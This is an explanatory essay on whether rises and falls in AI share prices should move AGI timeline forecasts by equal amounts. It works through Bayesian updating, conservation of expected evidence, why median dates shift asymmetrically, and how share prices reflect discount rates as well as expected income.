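# Should market booms and downturns move AGI timeline forecasts by equal amounts?

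## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so forecasters give probabilities for different dates and revise them as evidence comes in. They disagree about whether share prices count as evidence. If a crash in AI shares should make a forecaster expect AGI later, it seems that a boom should make the same forecaster expect it sooner. It is harder to say how much sooner, and whether the two shifts should be the same size.

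In October 2025, a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked other readers how much further away they would think AGI was if an AI bubble burst. Rogelberg (2026) defines a bubble as a state in which assets are valued far above their intrinsic worth. The participant strongly suspected that AI was in one. Investors were paying for large productivity gains that the evidence did not yet show, and each tenfold increase in computing power seemed to bring less improvement than the one before while costing far more. The participant was also suspicious of deals in which two companies pay each other and both book the money as revenue.

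One reply distinguished two roles for finance. It can be an input to AGI, since money buys chips and pays researchers, and a crash could leave companies unable to train new models even if the technology were close to working. It can also be an indicator, since the level of investment may be a clue to how near AGI is. The replier expected a crash to change timelines significantly by reducing funding, but considered it weak evidence of how near AGI is, because a bubble can burst for reasons unrelated to the models, such as export controls on rare earths or trouble at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Direct information about what models can do seemed a better guide. The replier added that any updating on market moves has to be "at least somewhat symmetrical", so if a collapse would lengthen someone's timelines, extraordinary growth should shorten them for the same reason.

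### What symmetry could mean

"Somewhat" can be read in a weak or a strong sense. The weak reading, which this report calls the same-sign rule, is that if a fall lengthens timelines, a rise for the same reason must shorten them. The strong reading, the equal-size rule, adds that a rise and a fall of the same size must shift the forecast by equal amounts in opposite directions.

A person can accept the weak rule and reject the strong one without any inconsistency. Picture a commuter who wants to know how long the next bus will be. The stop usually has ten people at it. If twenty are waiting, the last bus probably left some time ago and the next one is near. If nobody is waiting, a bus has probably just gone. A crowd therefore shortens the expected wait and an empty stop lengthens it, as the same-sign rule requires. But a crowd of twenty may only mean that a nearby school has let its pupils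 out, whereas an empty stop at rush hour has hardly any explanation except a bus that has just left. Ten extra people might take two minutes off the commuter's estimate, and ten missing people might add eight. (Crowds then have to turn up more often than empty stops, because probability theory requires expected updates to come to zero.)

The equal-size rule also needs a scale. A share that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends a quarter below where it started, so equal percentages are not equal moves. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by some date can raise that figure by ten percentage points but cannot lower it by ten. Observers also disagree about what counts as a burst. Rogelberg reports that John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, had concluded by March 2026 that the bubble in AI shares had already burst. Yet the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy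 American index, closed at a record on 6 October, according to UA.News' *US Nasdaq loses yearly gains amid AI stock sell-off* (2026).

Bouchard (2025) rejects equal-sized updates in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post on the same forum, and holds that a burst would be a strong signal that optimism about AI was a mistake. A commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that share prices can be high without investors expecting AGI, since a model that only made office workers much more productive would still be very valuable. Bouchard agreed, called the situation "asymmetric", and compared it to chess. If computers could not play competent chess, it would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue could play it in 1996 and AGI did not follow. On Bouchard's reading of analysts' reports, investors are paying for fairly ordinary products such as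 customer-service chatbots. If so, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that AGI is near, while their disappointment would mean that AI had fallen short even as an ordinary product.

The chess argument is sound as far as it goes, because failing a test that any AGI would pass is stronger evidence than passing it. It is less clear that a crash resembles failing at chess. Shares can fall because interest rates rose, or because a company built more data centres than it could fill, even if no AI system failed at anything. The same-sign rule can also be consistent with Bouchard's position, since evidence that is "not strong" may still be evidence.

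People who ask for symmetry sometimes mean equal scrutiny, which is examining rises and falls with the same care, including what caused each one and how much of it investors had already expected. Neither person in the October exchange did this. The person who opened the thread gave reasons to distrust the boom but none to distrust a crash. The person who replied listed innocent causes for a crash but none for a boom, such as cheaper borrowing or a fashion for technology shares. A forecaster can ask the same questions about a 20% rise and a 20% fall and still revise the forecast for only one of them.

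Bouchard wants a stricter standard for claims of imminent AGI, citing Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is compatible with equal scrutiny as long as a forecaster applies the doubt only once, by starting with a low probability. A forecaster who then also dismisses every rise because AGI would be extraordinary is counting the same doubt twice.

### What a timeline forecast contains

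A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. It gives the chance of arrival by 2030, by 2040 and so on, and the chance that AGI never arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a recent example, from a survey in April and May 2026. The institute asked AI experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year they expected this if it happened at all. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability. The experts' median year, if it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance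 by 2065.

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Forecasters quote the median because an average often makes no sense here. In this survey, a fifth of the probability goes to no agreed AGI before 2100, and an average can't include "never". Even among dated outcomes, moving the most distant ones from 2200 to 2900 would make the average later without changing the median.

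The 2050 figure leaves out that fifth, however. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those dates. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of separate answers. Definitions matter at least as much. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses a different definition. In late October 2025, around the time of the forum thread, its median answer was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Different people answered the two questions, half a year apart, so the seventeen-year gap doesn't measure disagreement about a single event.

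A median can also stay the same while the forecast changes. A crash might lead someone to halve their probability of AGI by 2030, from 10% to 5%, without changing their median of 2050. When medians do move, the reasons often have little to do with the stock market. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters who had promised to update "in both directions" moved their median dates for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. They relied mainly on new measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. They also cited the fast-growing revenue of AI coding tools, but not share prices.

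### Why a price is a bet on the future

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on the profits investors expect and the return they want. That return is called the discount rate, because investors use it to mark down future income. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $10 a year indefinitely and want a return of 5%. They will pay $200 for it, because $10 is 5% of $200. If they come to expect $12 a year, the price rises to $240. If they instead come to want a return of 6%, the price falls by a sixth, to about $167, even though they expect the same profits as before.

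A share price already reflects what investors expect. If everyone expects a chipmaker to double its profit and it does, its share price should not move on the day of the announcement. Only the surprise move, the part of a price change that investors did not expect, provides new information.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, often a government, promises fixed payments, and the yield is the return a buyer earns at today's price. A bond that will pay $105 in a year yields 5% to someone who buys it for $100, and just under 3% to someone who pays $102. When investors rush into bonds, prices rise and yields fall, as UA.News reported happening with US government bonds during the sell-off in AI shares in November 2026. The real interest rate is the yield after expected inflation. Someone who lends for thirty years at a fixed rate is betting on inflation and on what else the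 money could have earned in that time. Some economists therefore use long-term real rates to infer investors' beliefs about transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival.

### The information route and the funding route

Markets can affect timeline forecasts by two routes, which follow from the forum reply's distinction between indicator and input. On the information route, prices reveal some of what investors believe about AI, and a forecaster who thinks investors are well informed can learn from them. On the funding route, prices change how much money, and therefore how much computing power, goes into AI, so the market is one cause of the outcome being forecast.

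If a false rumour starts a market panic, a forecaster who knows the rumour is false learns nothing about AI from the fall in prices. But AGI may still come later if the panic stops companies from borrowing to build data centres. If investors instead lower their opinion of AI for good reasons, while every leading laboratory has years of cash in the bank, the forecaster may learn something about AI even though research continues unchanged for now.

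The two effects can even move a forecast in opposite directions. In October 2026 Meta's shares fell nearly 7% after it raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off*. More spending buys more computing power, which should bring AGI nearer if it makes any difference. But the fall in the shares may mean that investors doubted the spending would pay off, and a forecaster who trusts their judgement might predict a later date for AGI. Meta's profit was also below expectations, so the whole fall can't be attributed to doubts about AI.

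How much the funding route matters depends on whether the money pays for the kind of work AGI needs, and participants in the October thread disagreed on this. One had the impression that nearly all the new capital was going into turning language models into products. Another answered that the laboratories were doing a bit of everything, including basic research. A forecaster could reasonably think that booms and downturns should move forecasts by equal amounts through one route but not through the other.

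### What a one-sided habit does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster moves their median AGI date six months later each time AI shares drop sharply, and does nothing when they recover. After ten drops and ten full recoveries, prices are back where they began, but the median date is five years later than it was. A forecaster who reacts only to booms drifts towards earlier dates in the same way. Anyone who knows the habit can predict the drift, and a forecaster who can predict where the forecast will end up should move it there now. People consider these dates when they choose careers and award grants, so the error can affect those decisions.

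Drift alone does not prove the habit, since a run of real bad news would produce the same drift. Bouchard noted that the Metaculus median had slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025 and calculated that, at three years per year, it would reach 2057 by 2033, but conceded that the extrapolation was ridiculous. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had the largest errors. Todd did not tie the errors to share prices. However, Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears* (2026) reported that by early November the Nasdaq 100 index had entered its third correction of the year, a fall of more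 than 10% from a peak. A forecaster who expected slower progress after each correction, and ignored the recoveries in between, would have added to a mistake that most forecasters were already making.

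## What probability theory requires of good and bad market news

Probability theory allows a forecaster to react more strongly to crashes than to booms, but not to expect the forecast to move in one direction on average. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that AGI is either near, meaning that it arrives by 2030, or far, meaning that it arrives later or never. A forecaster who gives "near" a probability of 40% gives it odds of 40 to 60, or two thirds. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

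odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the news is if AGI is near than if it is far. If a boom is 1.5 times as probable when AGI is near, a boom raises the odds that AGI is near from 2/3 to 1, and the probability from 40% to 50%.

The starting odds matter as much as the news. Liang (2022), a set of lecture notes titled *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical condition that 1% of people have. A test comes back positive for 95% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. That result raises the odds of having the condition from 1:99 to 19:99, or a probability of about 16%. A forecaster who starts at 1% for AGI by 2030 would also reach only 16% after equally strong news. Bouchard's doubt about extraordinary claims belongs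 in these starting odds.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so it is often easier to work with the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, where multiplication becomes addition. A likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.69 to the log-odds, a ratio of 1/2 subtracts 0.69, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The same evidence always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, wherever the forecaster starts. The shift in a percentage depends on the starting point, and the shift in a forecast date depends on it even more.

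### Why expected updates sum to zero

Suppose that next year will bring a boom in AI shares, a crash or an ordinary year. The forecaster starts at 40% and thinks a boom is somewhat more likely if AGI is near and a crash is more likely if it is far off. The probabilities in the first two rows below are illustrative, and the rest follows from them.

| | Boom | Ordinary year | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
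| Probability if AGI is near | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Probability if AGI is far | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Overall probability | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New probability of AGI by 2030 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Change in percentage points | +10 | 0 | −15 |

The boom would raise the forecast by ten points and the crash would lower it by fifteen, but the forecaster considers the boom more likely (24% versus 16%). The average change is therefore (0.24 × 10) − (0.16 × 15) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 points.

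This will happen with any numbers. The probability that AGI is near, given a boom, is the chance of both divided by the chance of a boom. Multiplying it by the chance of a boom therefore gives the chance of both, which is 12% here. The same step gives 24% for "near and an ordinary year" and 4% for "near and a crash". Exactly one of the three kinds of year has to happen, so these add up to the forecaster's original 40% probability that AGI is near.

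This result is called conservation of expected evidence. For an observation that either happens or doesn't, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives the formula D1·P(E) = −D2·P(¬E), where D1 is the change in belief if the evidence E appears and D2 is the change if it doesn't. Economists say that beliefs are a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect more information to change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

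People can often predict the direction of their next update, even though the average change they should expect is zero. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that has the result. They should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%, but they can't adopt the higher figure in advance because there is a 1% chance that their confidence will fall to zero. According to Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), the claim that direction is unpredictable holds exactly only in symmetric cases, where the starting belief is 50-50 and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

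You can even be likely to grow more confident in something that probably won't happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign to that effect after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is therefore 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign after the first mile, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see one, which would lower it to zero. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to move their AGI forecast slightly later in most months may be consistent, provided that a rare month could move it much earlier.

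Conservation of expected evidence limits how likely you can think a large upward revision is. Carlsmith points out that you should never think there is more than a one-in-x chance that your probability will grow x-fold. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 50%. If they thought it 20% likely to reach 50%, those cases alone would bring their average future estimate to at least 10%, twice their current one. So a forecaster who thinks another boom year is 60% likely can't consistently plan to double their probability when it comes.

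### Why the sizes can differ

In the example above, the crash moves the forecast one and a half times as far as the boom because the forecaster considers a boom one and a half times as likely. These two ratios must match whenever an ordinary year leaves the forecast unchanged. In that case, a forecaster who follows the equal-size rule, measured in percentage points, is assuming that booms and crashes are equally common. A forecaster who thinks booms are more common, and who updates on crashes at all, must update more on a crash than on a boom.

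Probability theory allows a forecast to rise and fall by almost any combination of amounts. Liang proves that for any set of new probabilities that averages to the old one, some form of evidence would produce it. Suppose a forecaster at 40% wants to treat a crash as serious and its absence as nearly meaningless, with a 10% chance of dropping to 22% and a 90% chance of rising to 42%. These average to 40%. The forecaster can find the evidence that would justify them by multiplying each new probability by the chance of reaching it and dividing by the starting probability. A crash must have a probability of 5.5% if AGI is near (0.22 × 0.10 ÷ 0.40) and 13% if it is far (0.78 × 0.10 ÷ 0.60). Asking whether those figures are believable is a better test than asking whether the reactions look balanced.

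Demski notes that probability theory requires a balance between making an observation and not making it, which need not mean observing the opposite. The counterpart of a crash is therefore any year without one, whether ordinary or a boom. The forum reply of October 2025 made a slightly different comparison, between a collapse and extraordinary growth. If the forecaster in the table above looked only at whether a crash had happened, each year without one would raise the probability from 40% to about 43%.

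A boom may even provide no evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a crash is still 10% likely if AGI is near and 20% likely if it is far, but a boom is 20% likely in both cases. An ordinary year is then 70% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely if it is far. A crash still lowers the probability that AGI is near from 40% to 25%, a boom leaves it at 40%, and an ordinary year raises it to just under 44%. Only the ordinary years offset the crash. A forecaster who responds to crashes and ignores booms can therefore be consistent, but only by moving AGI a little nearer in each ordinary year. A forecaster who adds six months after every sharp fall and otherwise changes nothing fails to make that adjustment.

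Bouchard's chess comparison fits this pattern. A chess-playing computer is only weak evidence for imminent AGI, because most people who doubt AGI also expect computers to play chess. Conservation of expected evidence allows this evidence to be very weak, but it would be zero only if computers had no chance of failing at chess.

### When a rise and a fall count equally

A boom and a crash shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions when their likelihood ratios are reciprocals, such as 2 and 1/2. This happens when the two hypotheses give mirror-image distributions of market moves, so that a 20% rise is as probable if AGI is near as a 20% fall is if AGI is far. Share prices tend to rise over time under either hypothesis, so the distributions would have to mirror each other around the expected return, not around zero, and the forecaster would have to compare deviations from that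 return.

The first example fails this test. Its boom has a ratio of 1.5, so an equal crash would need a ratio of two thirds, but its crash has a ratio of one half. If each year's result depends only on whether AGI is near, a boom followed by a crash would therefore leave the forecaster at 33% instead of 40%.

Even reciprocal ratios produce equal changes in percentage points only from a starting probability of 50%:

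| Starting probability | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 1/2 | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 5.3% | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 40% | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.1 points | 15.0 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |
| 80% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 8.9 points | 13.3 points |

A sceptic who gives near-term AGI a 10% probability has more room to move up than down, so equally strong evidence raises the forecast more than it lowers it. This is a problem for a sceptic who wants a crash to count for more than a boom. Suppose a boom is twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is far, and so adds 8.2 points. To subtract as many points, a crash would have to be six times as probable if AGI is far as if it is near, and to subtract more, it would have to be more than six times as probable. Bouchard may be right that a crash would be such strong evidence, but a sceptic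 has to argue for that, because it doesn't follow from the low starting probability.

A different model gives equal updates on a scale of dates or quantities. Suppose that a forecaster's uncertainty about some quantity follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, and that the market supplies a reading of it equal to the true value plus an error, also normal, centred on zero and unrelated to the truth. Liang gives the standard result:

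new mean = old mean + k × (reading − old mean)

Here k is the forecaster's variance (the standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If a forecaster's mean date for AGI is 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years, and a market reading has an error with a standard deviation of twenty years, then k is 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2. A reading of 2040 moves the mean one year earlier, to 2044, and a reading of 2050 moves it one year later, to 2046. A reading of 2045 leaves it unchanged. In all three cases the forecaster becomes slightly more certain, with a standard deviation of about nine years.

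This is the strongest argument for the equal-size rule, and it depends on all of its assumptions. If large upward errors are more common than large downward ones, as they might be when fashion drives buying, a big rise is more likely than a big fall to be an error, so it moves the forecast less. A normal distribution also doesn't describe arrival dates very well, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive centuries from now.

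### Why an expected boom carries no news

Under Bayes' rule, a boom should not change an AGI timeline forecast if the boom was equally probable whether AGI was near or far. In *Good News and Bad News*, which gave economists a formal definition of these terms, Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal neutral, meaning that it leaves every forecaster's probabilities unchanged. A boom caused by an interest rate cut might come close to being neutral if the cut had nothing to do with AI.

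A boom can also barely change a forecast because the forecaster was nearly sure it would happen. If a boom has a probability of 98% when AGI is near and 93% when it is far, a forecaster who puts the chance of near AGI at 40% considers a boom 95% likely. If the boom comes, the forecast rises to about 41%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 16%. These unequal moves don't show bias, because a 95% chance of rising by about 1.3 points offsets a 5% chance of falling by 24.

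Investors make a similar calculation when they set prices. Suppose they want an average return of 8% a year from a share and think it has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its value. In the other 90% of cases, the share must gain 13.3% on average, because 0.9 × 13.3% − 0.1 × 40% = 8%. A holder who sees a 13% gain has learned little more than that the crash didn't happen this year. After several such years, the chart looks like a run of good news, even though each gain was what investors expected if there was no crash.

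Market news should change a forecast only if it gives the forecaster new evidence. Suppose a piece of evidence surprises investors, but the forecaster has already seen it, for example by testing a new model before its maker announced it. The price will move, but the forecaster should not revise their view of the model in response, because that would count the same evidence twice.

When people select the evidence they present, Demski's rule is to estimate how convincing their case should look given that selection, then update on the difference between that estimate and how convincing it actually looks. For example, executives usually describe AI sales favourably in company announcements, so a favourable description that is weaker than usual can be bad news.

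### When a boom and a crash point the same way

Even the same-sign rule can fail. Suppose that approaching AGI would make markets turbulent, because investors would know that some companies were about to gain enormously and others to lose their business, without knowing which. Booms and crashes would both become likelier:

| | Boom | Calm year | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if AGI is near | 30% | 50% | 20% |
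| Probability if AGI is far | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Overall probability | 21% | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| New probability, starting from 40% | 57% | 31% | 57% |

A crash now makes the forecaster expect AGI sooner, by as much as a boom does. Conservation still holds because a calm year, which is more likely than a boom and a crash combined, lowers the forecast by a little over nine points. The forecaster has to accept that drop, because treating a boom, a crash and a calm year all as signs that AGI is near would mean the forecast could only rise. If the forecaster states all three reactions before the year begins, that mistake is hard to make. A forecaster who waits until after a crash can always use the turbulence theory to save a prediction, and nobody can check what they would have concluded from a calm year.

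Milgrom found the exact condition under which higher prices are better evidence for near AGI for every forecaster who isn't already certain, whatever their starting probabilities. Statisticians call it the monotone likelihood ratio property. A higher signal must favor higher values of the unknown quantity over lower ones more strongly than a lower signal does. With just two hypotheses, this means the likelihood ratio must keep rising as the signal rises. In the first example, the ratios from crash to boom are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the condition holds. In the turbulent example, they are 2, 0.67 and 2, so it fails.

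Milgrom applied the condition to a simple securities market and proved that good news about a security's future returns raises its price. A forecaster has to infer the news from the price, and then infer the date of AGI from the company's returns. Neither inference follows from Milgrom's proof. A fall in the discount rate can raise a price without any news about returns, and a company can have excellent prospects even if AGI is a century away.

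The trouble can persist even when errors in market prices are as likely to be upward as downward. Liang retells an example by Lagziel and Lehrer in which a journal editor relies on referees to grade papers on a nine-step scale from A+ to C−. A referee gives the correct grade 80% of the time, a grade two steps too high 10% of the time and one two steps too low 10% of the time. If the editor publishes only papers graded A or better, their true quality averages about B+. If the editor lowers the bar to A−, the average rises to A−. Papers that deserve an A are so much rarer than papers that deserve a B+ that most papers graded A are overrated B+ papers.

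Very large market rises might work in the same way. If breakthroughs are rare and overenthusiasm is common, such a rise could be a worse sign than a moderate one. Liang also cites a theorem by Chambers and Healy, which shows that for any uncertain quantity with upper and lower limits, a higher reading can be worse news than a lower one. This can happen even when the errors are symmetric, average zero and become less frequent with size.

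If errors are independent of the truth, a higher reading is always better news when the error distribution is log-concave, which means roughly that extreme errors become rare quickly. Normal distributions meet this condition, but Cauchy distributions, which look like bell curves with far more extreme values, do not. Suppose surprise moves centre on +10% if AGI is near and on −10% if it is far, with Cauchy errors that have a typical size of ten points. A surprise rise of 10% then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of AGI being near. A surprise rise of 100% has a ratio of only about 1.5, because a move that large is probably an error under either hypothesis. A fall shifts the log-odds down by as much as an equal rise shifts them up, but a forecaster who scaled the update to the size of the move would greatly overestimate the evidence from large moves.

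### Equal updates that are too large

A forecaster who moves up ten points after every good month and down ten points after every bad one can be irrational, even though the moves are equal in size. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) includes a second conservation result, about how much a belief should move in total. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. On average, a consistent forecaster's movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty, whatever process produces the evidence.

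The first example satisfies this. The squared change is 0.01 for the boom and 0.0225 for the crash, and their probability-weighted sum is 0.006. Uncertainty falls from 0.24 before the year begins to an average of 0.234 after it, which is also a difference of 0.006.

The squared changes in a 40% forecast should thus add up to 0.24, on average, by the day the question is settled. A ten-point move adds 0.01, so a forecaster who makes one every month reaches that total in two years, before the final move to 0% or 100%. A single record like this doesn't prove a mistake, since the total is only an average and some people do meet with unusually eventful evidence. If the average across many forecasts is too high, that suggests people are treating noise as if it were information.

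Drift is harder to interpret, because several years of steady movement can come from bias or from learning the truth. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that the probability assigned to the true hypothesis rises on average with each observation. In the first example, the forecast after one year averages 41.5% if AGI is near and 39% if it is far. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities of 40% and 60%, these average to 40%, so the forecaster can't anticipate the drift without knowing which hypothesis is true.

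These results also assume that the forecaster started with consistent beliefs. Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards. A consistent person at 5% should have thought such a rise less than 50% likely. Carlsmith concluded that the first number had probably been a mistake, and that in such cases it is best to say "oops" and correct it. Similarly, if a crash prompts a forecaster to look at the subject properly for the first time, their forecast may change far more than the crash justifies as evidence and still improve.

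### From probabilities to dates

People usually report timelines as median dates, and conservation does not hold for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses, one fast and one slow. Under each, AGI has a constant chance of arriving per unit of time if it has not already arrived, so the wait follows an exponential distribution. The median wait is 4 years under the fast hypothesis and 25 years under the slow one.

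The chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years is the average of the chances under the two hypotheses, ½ × 2^(−t/4) + ½ × 2^(−t/25). The median is 8.8 years, the value of t at which this average equals one half. It is much closer to 4 years than to 25 because most of the probability under the fast hypothesis falls in the early years.

Now suppose good market news has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the fast hypothesis and bad news has a ratio of 1/2. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the two are equal in every sense discussed so far. Good news raises the probability of the fast hypothesis to 66.7% and bad news lowers it to 33.3%, and the forecaster considers them equally likely.

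| | Before | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fast hypothesis | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Chance of AGI within ten years | 53.3% | 63.0% | 43.6% |
| Mean wait | 20.9 years | 15.9 years | 26.0 years |
| Median wait | 8.8 years | 6.4 years | 13.0 years |

The chance of AGI within ten years rises by 9.7 points on good news and falls by 9.7 points on bad news, and the mean wait changes by about five years in each case. The median moves 2.4 years earlier on good news and 4.2 years later on bad news. The forecaster responded correctly to equally strong evidence in both directions, but a reader who saw only the medians might think the forecaster overreacted to bad news.

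The mean stays in balance because the average of the possible updated means, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current mean. The median is the date when the cumulative probability curve crosses 50%, so raising or lowering the curve moves the median only slightly where the curve is steep and much further where it is flat. Timeline curves tend to be steep in the early years and have long flat tails, so the same change moves the median further when it moves later than when it moves earlier.

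This forecaster can expect the median to get later on average. The two possible medians average 9.7 years, almost a year more than today's 8.8. If tomorrow's news settled the matter, the median would become 4 or 25 years, an average of 14.5. The forecaster should not move to 14.5 today, because their present beliefs put a 50% chance on AGI within 8.8 years. An expected drift in the median may therefore not be a mistake, although an expected drift in the probability of AGI by a fixed date is. But when good news follows equally strong bad news, the odds return to where they began, and so must the median. A median that keeps getting later through ten market falls and ten full recoveries is still an error if the recoveries carry as much evidence as the falls.

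Bad news does not always move the median more than good news. A forecaster who gives the fast hypothesis a 20% probability has a median of 17.6 years. The same good news lowers it by 4.6 years, to 13.0, while the same bad news raises it by only a little over three, to about 21. Bad news cannot raise the median past 25 years, its value under the slow hypothesis alone, and this forecaster is already close to that limit. In this model, when good and bad news are equally strong, bad news moves the median more for people who are undecided, and good news moves it more for people who already lean towards slow progress.

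The passage of time alone also shifts the median. If a year passes without AGI or any market news, the probability of the fast hypothesis falls from 50% to 46%, because AGI had a 16% chance of arriving that year under the fast hypothesis and a 3% chance under the slow one. The median wait, counted from the new date, is now 9.6 years, so the median date has moved about 1.7 years later. The forecaster could have predicted this shift with 91% probability. The other 9% was the chance that AGI would arrive during the year, which offsets the delay when the mean date is averaged over both outcomes. If AI shares had crashed that year, the forecaster could easily have blamed the crash for all of the delay. Part of the Metaculus median's slip from 2030 to 2033 during 2025 may have come from the passage of time, though the model is far too simple to estimate how much.

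Some forecasts look more symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Counting from late October 2025, the Metaculus range ran from about 3 years to 19.7 years with a median of 7.7, so the median was about 2.6 times the lower end and the upper end was about 2.6 times the median. If a forecaster's uncertainty and the market's errors are both normally distributed on this scale, equally surprising market readings in opposite directions divide or multiply the median wait by the same factor. With a factor of 1.25, a wait of 7.7 years becomes 6.2 or 9.6, which is a year and a half earlier or almost two years later.

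The mean date would avoid these problems, but a forecaster who gives some probability to "never" doesn't have one. The chance of AGI by a fixed year always exists and obeys conservation. To check their reactions to the market, forecasters can write down before a year begins what that chance would be after a boom, a downturn or an ordinary year. They can then weight each answer by how likely that outcome seems and see whether the average matches today's figure.

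## What a rise or fall in share prices can tell a forecaster

A forecaster who wants a realistic likelihood ratio for a crash has to know why share prices move, and news about AI is only one of the reasons. Economists often start from an accounting identity that John Campbell and Robert Shiller developed in the 1980s, which splits a surprise move into two parts:

surprise move ≈ news about future income − news about future discount rates

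The second part has a minus sign because a higher discount rate lowers the price. A simpler formula, the Gordon growth model, shows why the two parts are hard to separate. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) explains that the model sets a share's price equal to its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the dividend's growth rate. Suppose a share pays $3 a year, investors discount at 8% and they expect growth of 5%. The gap is 3%, so the price is $100. If investors either raise their growth forecast to 5.5% or lower their discount rate to 7.5%, the gap narrows to 2.5% and the price rises to $120, so a forecaster can't tell from the price alone which one changed.

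Changes in the discount rate most affect the share prices of fast-growing companies, which include many AI companies. For example, a half-point rise could cut the price of a fast-growing company's share by 14%, while a share with the same discount rate and no growth would lose only 6%.

In this model, a fall also reflects a larger change in the growth forecast than a rise of the same size. Raising the forecast by 0.5 percentage points raises the price by 20%, but it takes a cut of 0.75 points to lower the price by 20%. Even a fall of 16.7%, which would cancel a 20% rise, takes a cut of 0.6 points. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model assumes that growth stays constant forever, which is a poor description of any AI company.

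The identity has no separate term for sentiment. If fashion pushes a price above what future income justifies, people who buy at that price will earn lower returns, which appear in the identity as a fall in the discount rate. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which evaluates whether AI is in a financial bubble, lists four reasons a price can be high: high expected income, a low discount rate, valuable options to expand later, and buyers who expect to resell at a higher price. It concludes that no single test can settle the question. Statistical tests can detect explosive prices, for example, but can't prove that investors are irrational.

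News about income may explain the smaller part of most market moves. Campbell and Ammer's *What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (1991) applied the decomposition to monthly postwar American data. It found that news about future excess returns (returns above the safe interest rate) accounted for much of the movement in share prices.

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, had already raised the problem in a different way. If a price is the best forecast of the value of future dividends, the value that eventually materialises equals the price plus a forecast error. In a good forecast, the error has no relation to the forecast itself, so:

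variance of outcomes = variance of prices + variance of errors

Prices should therefore vary less than the outcomes they forecast. Econlib compares this to weather forecasts, in which predicted temperatures stay closer to long-run averages than actual temperatures do. Shiller found that share prices instead varied more than the outcomes they forecast. Forty years later, Anghel and Caraiani (2021) found that share prices still move too much to be explained by dividends, though less so.

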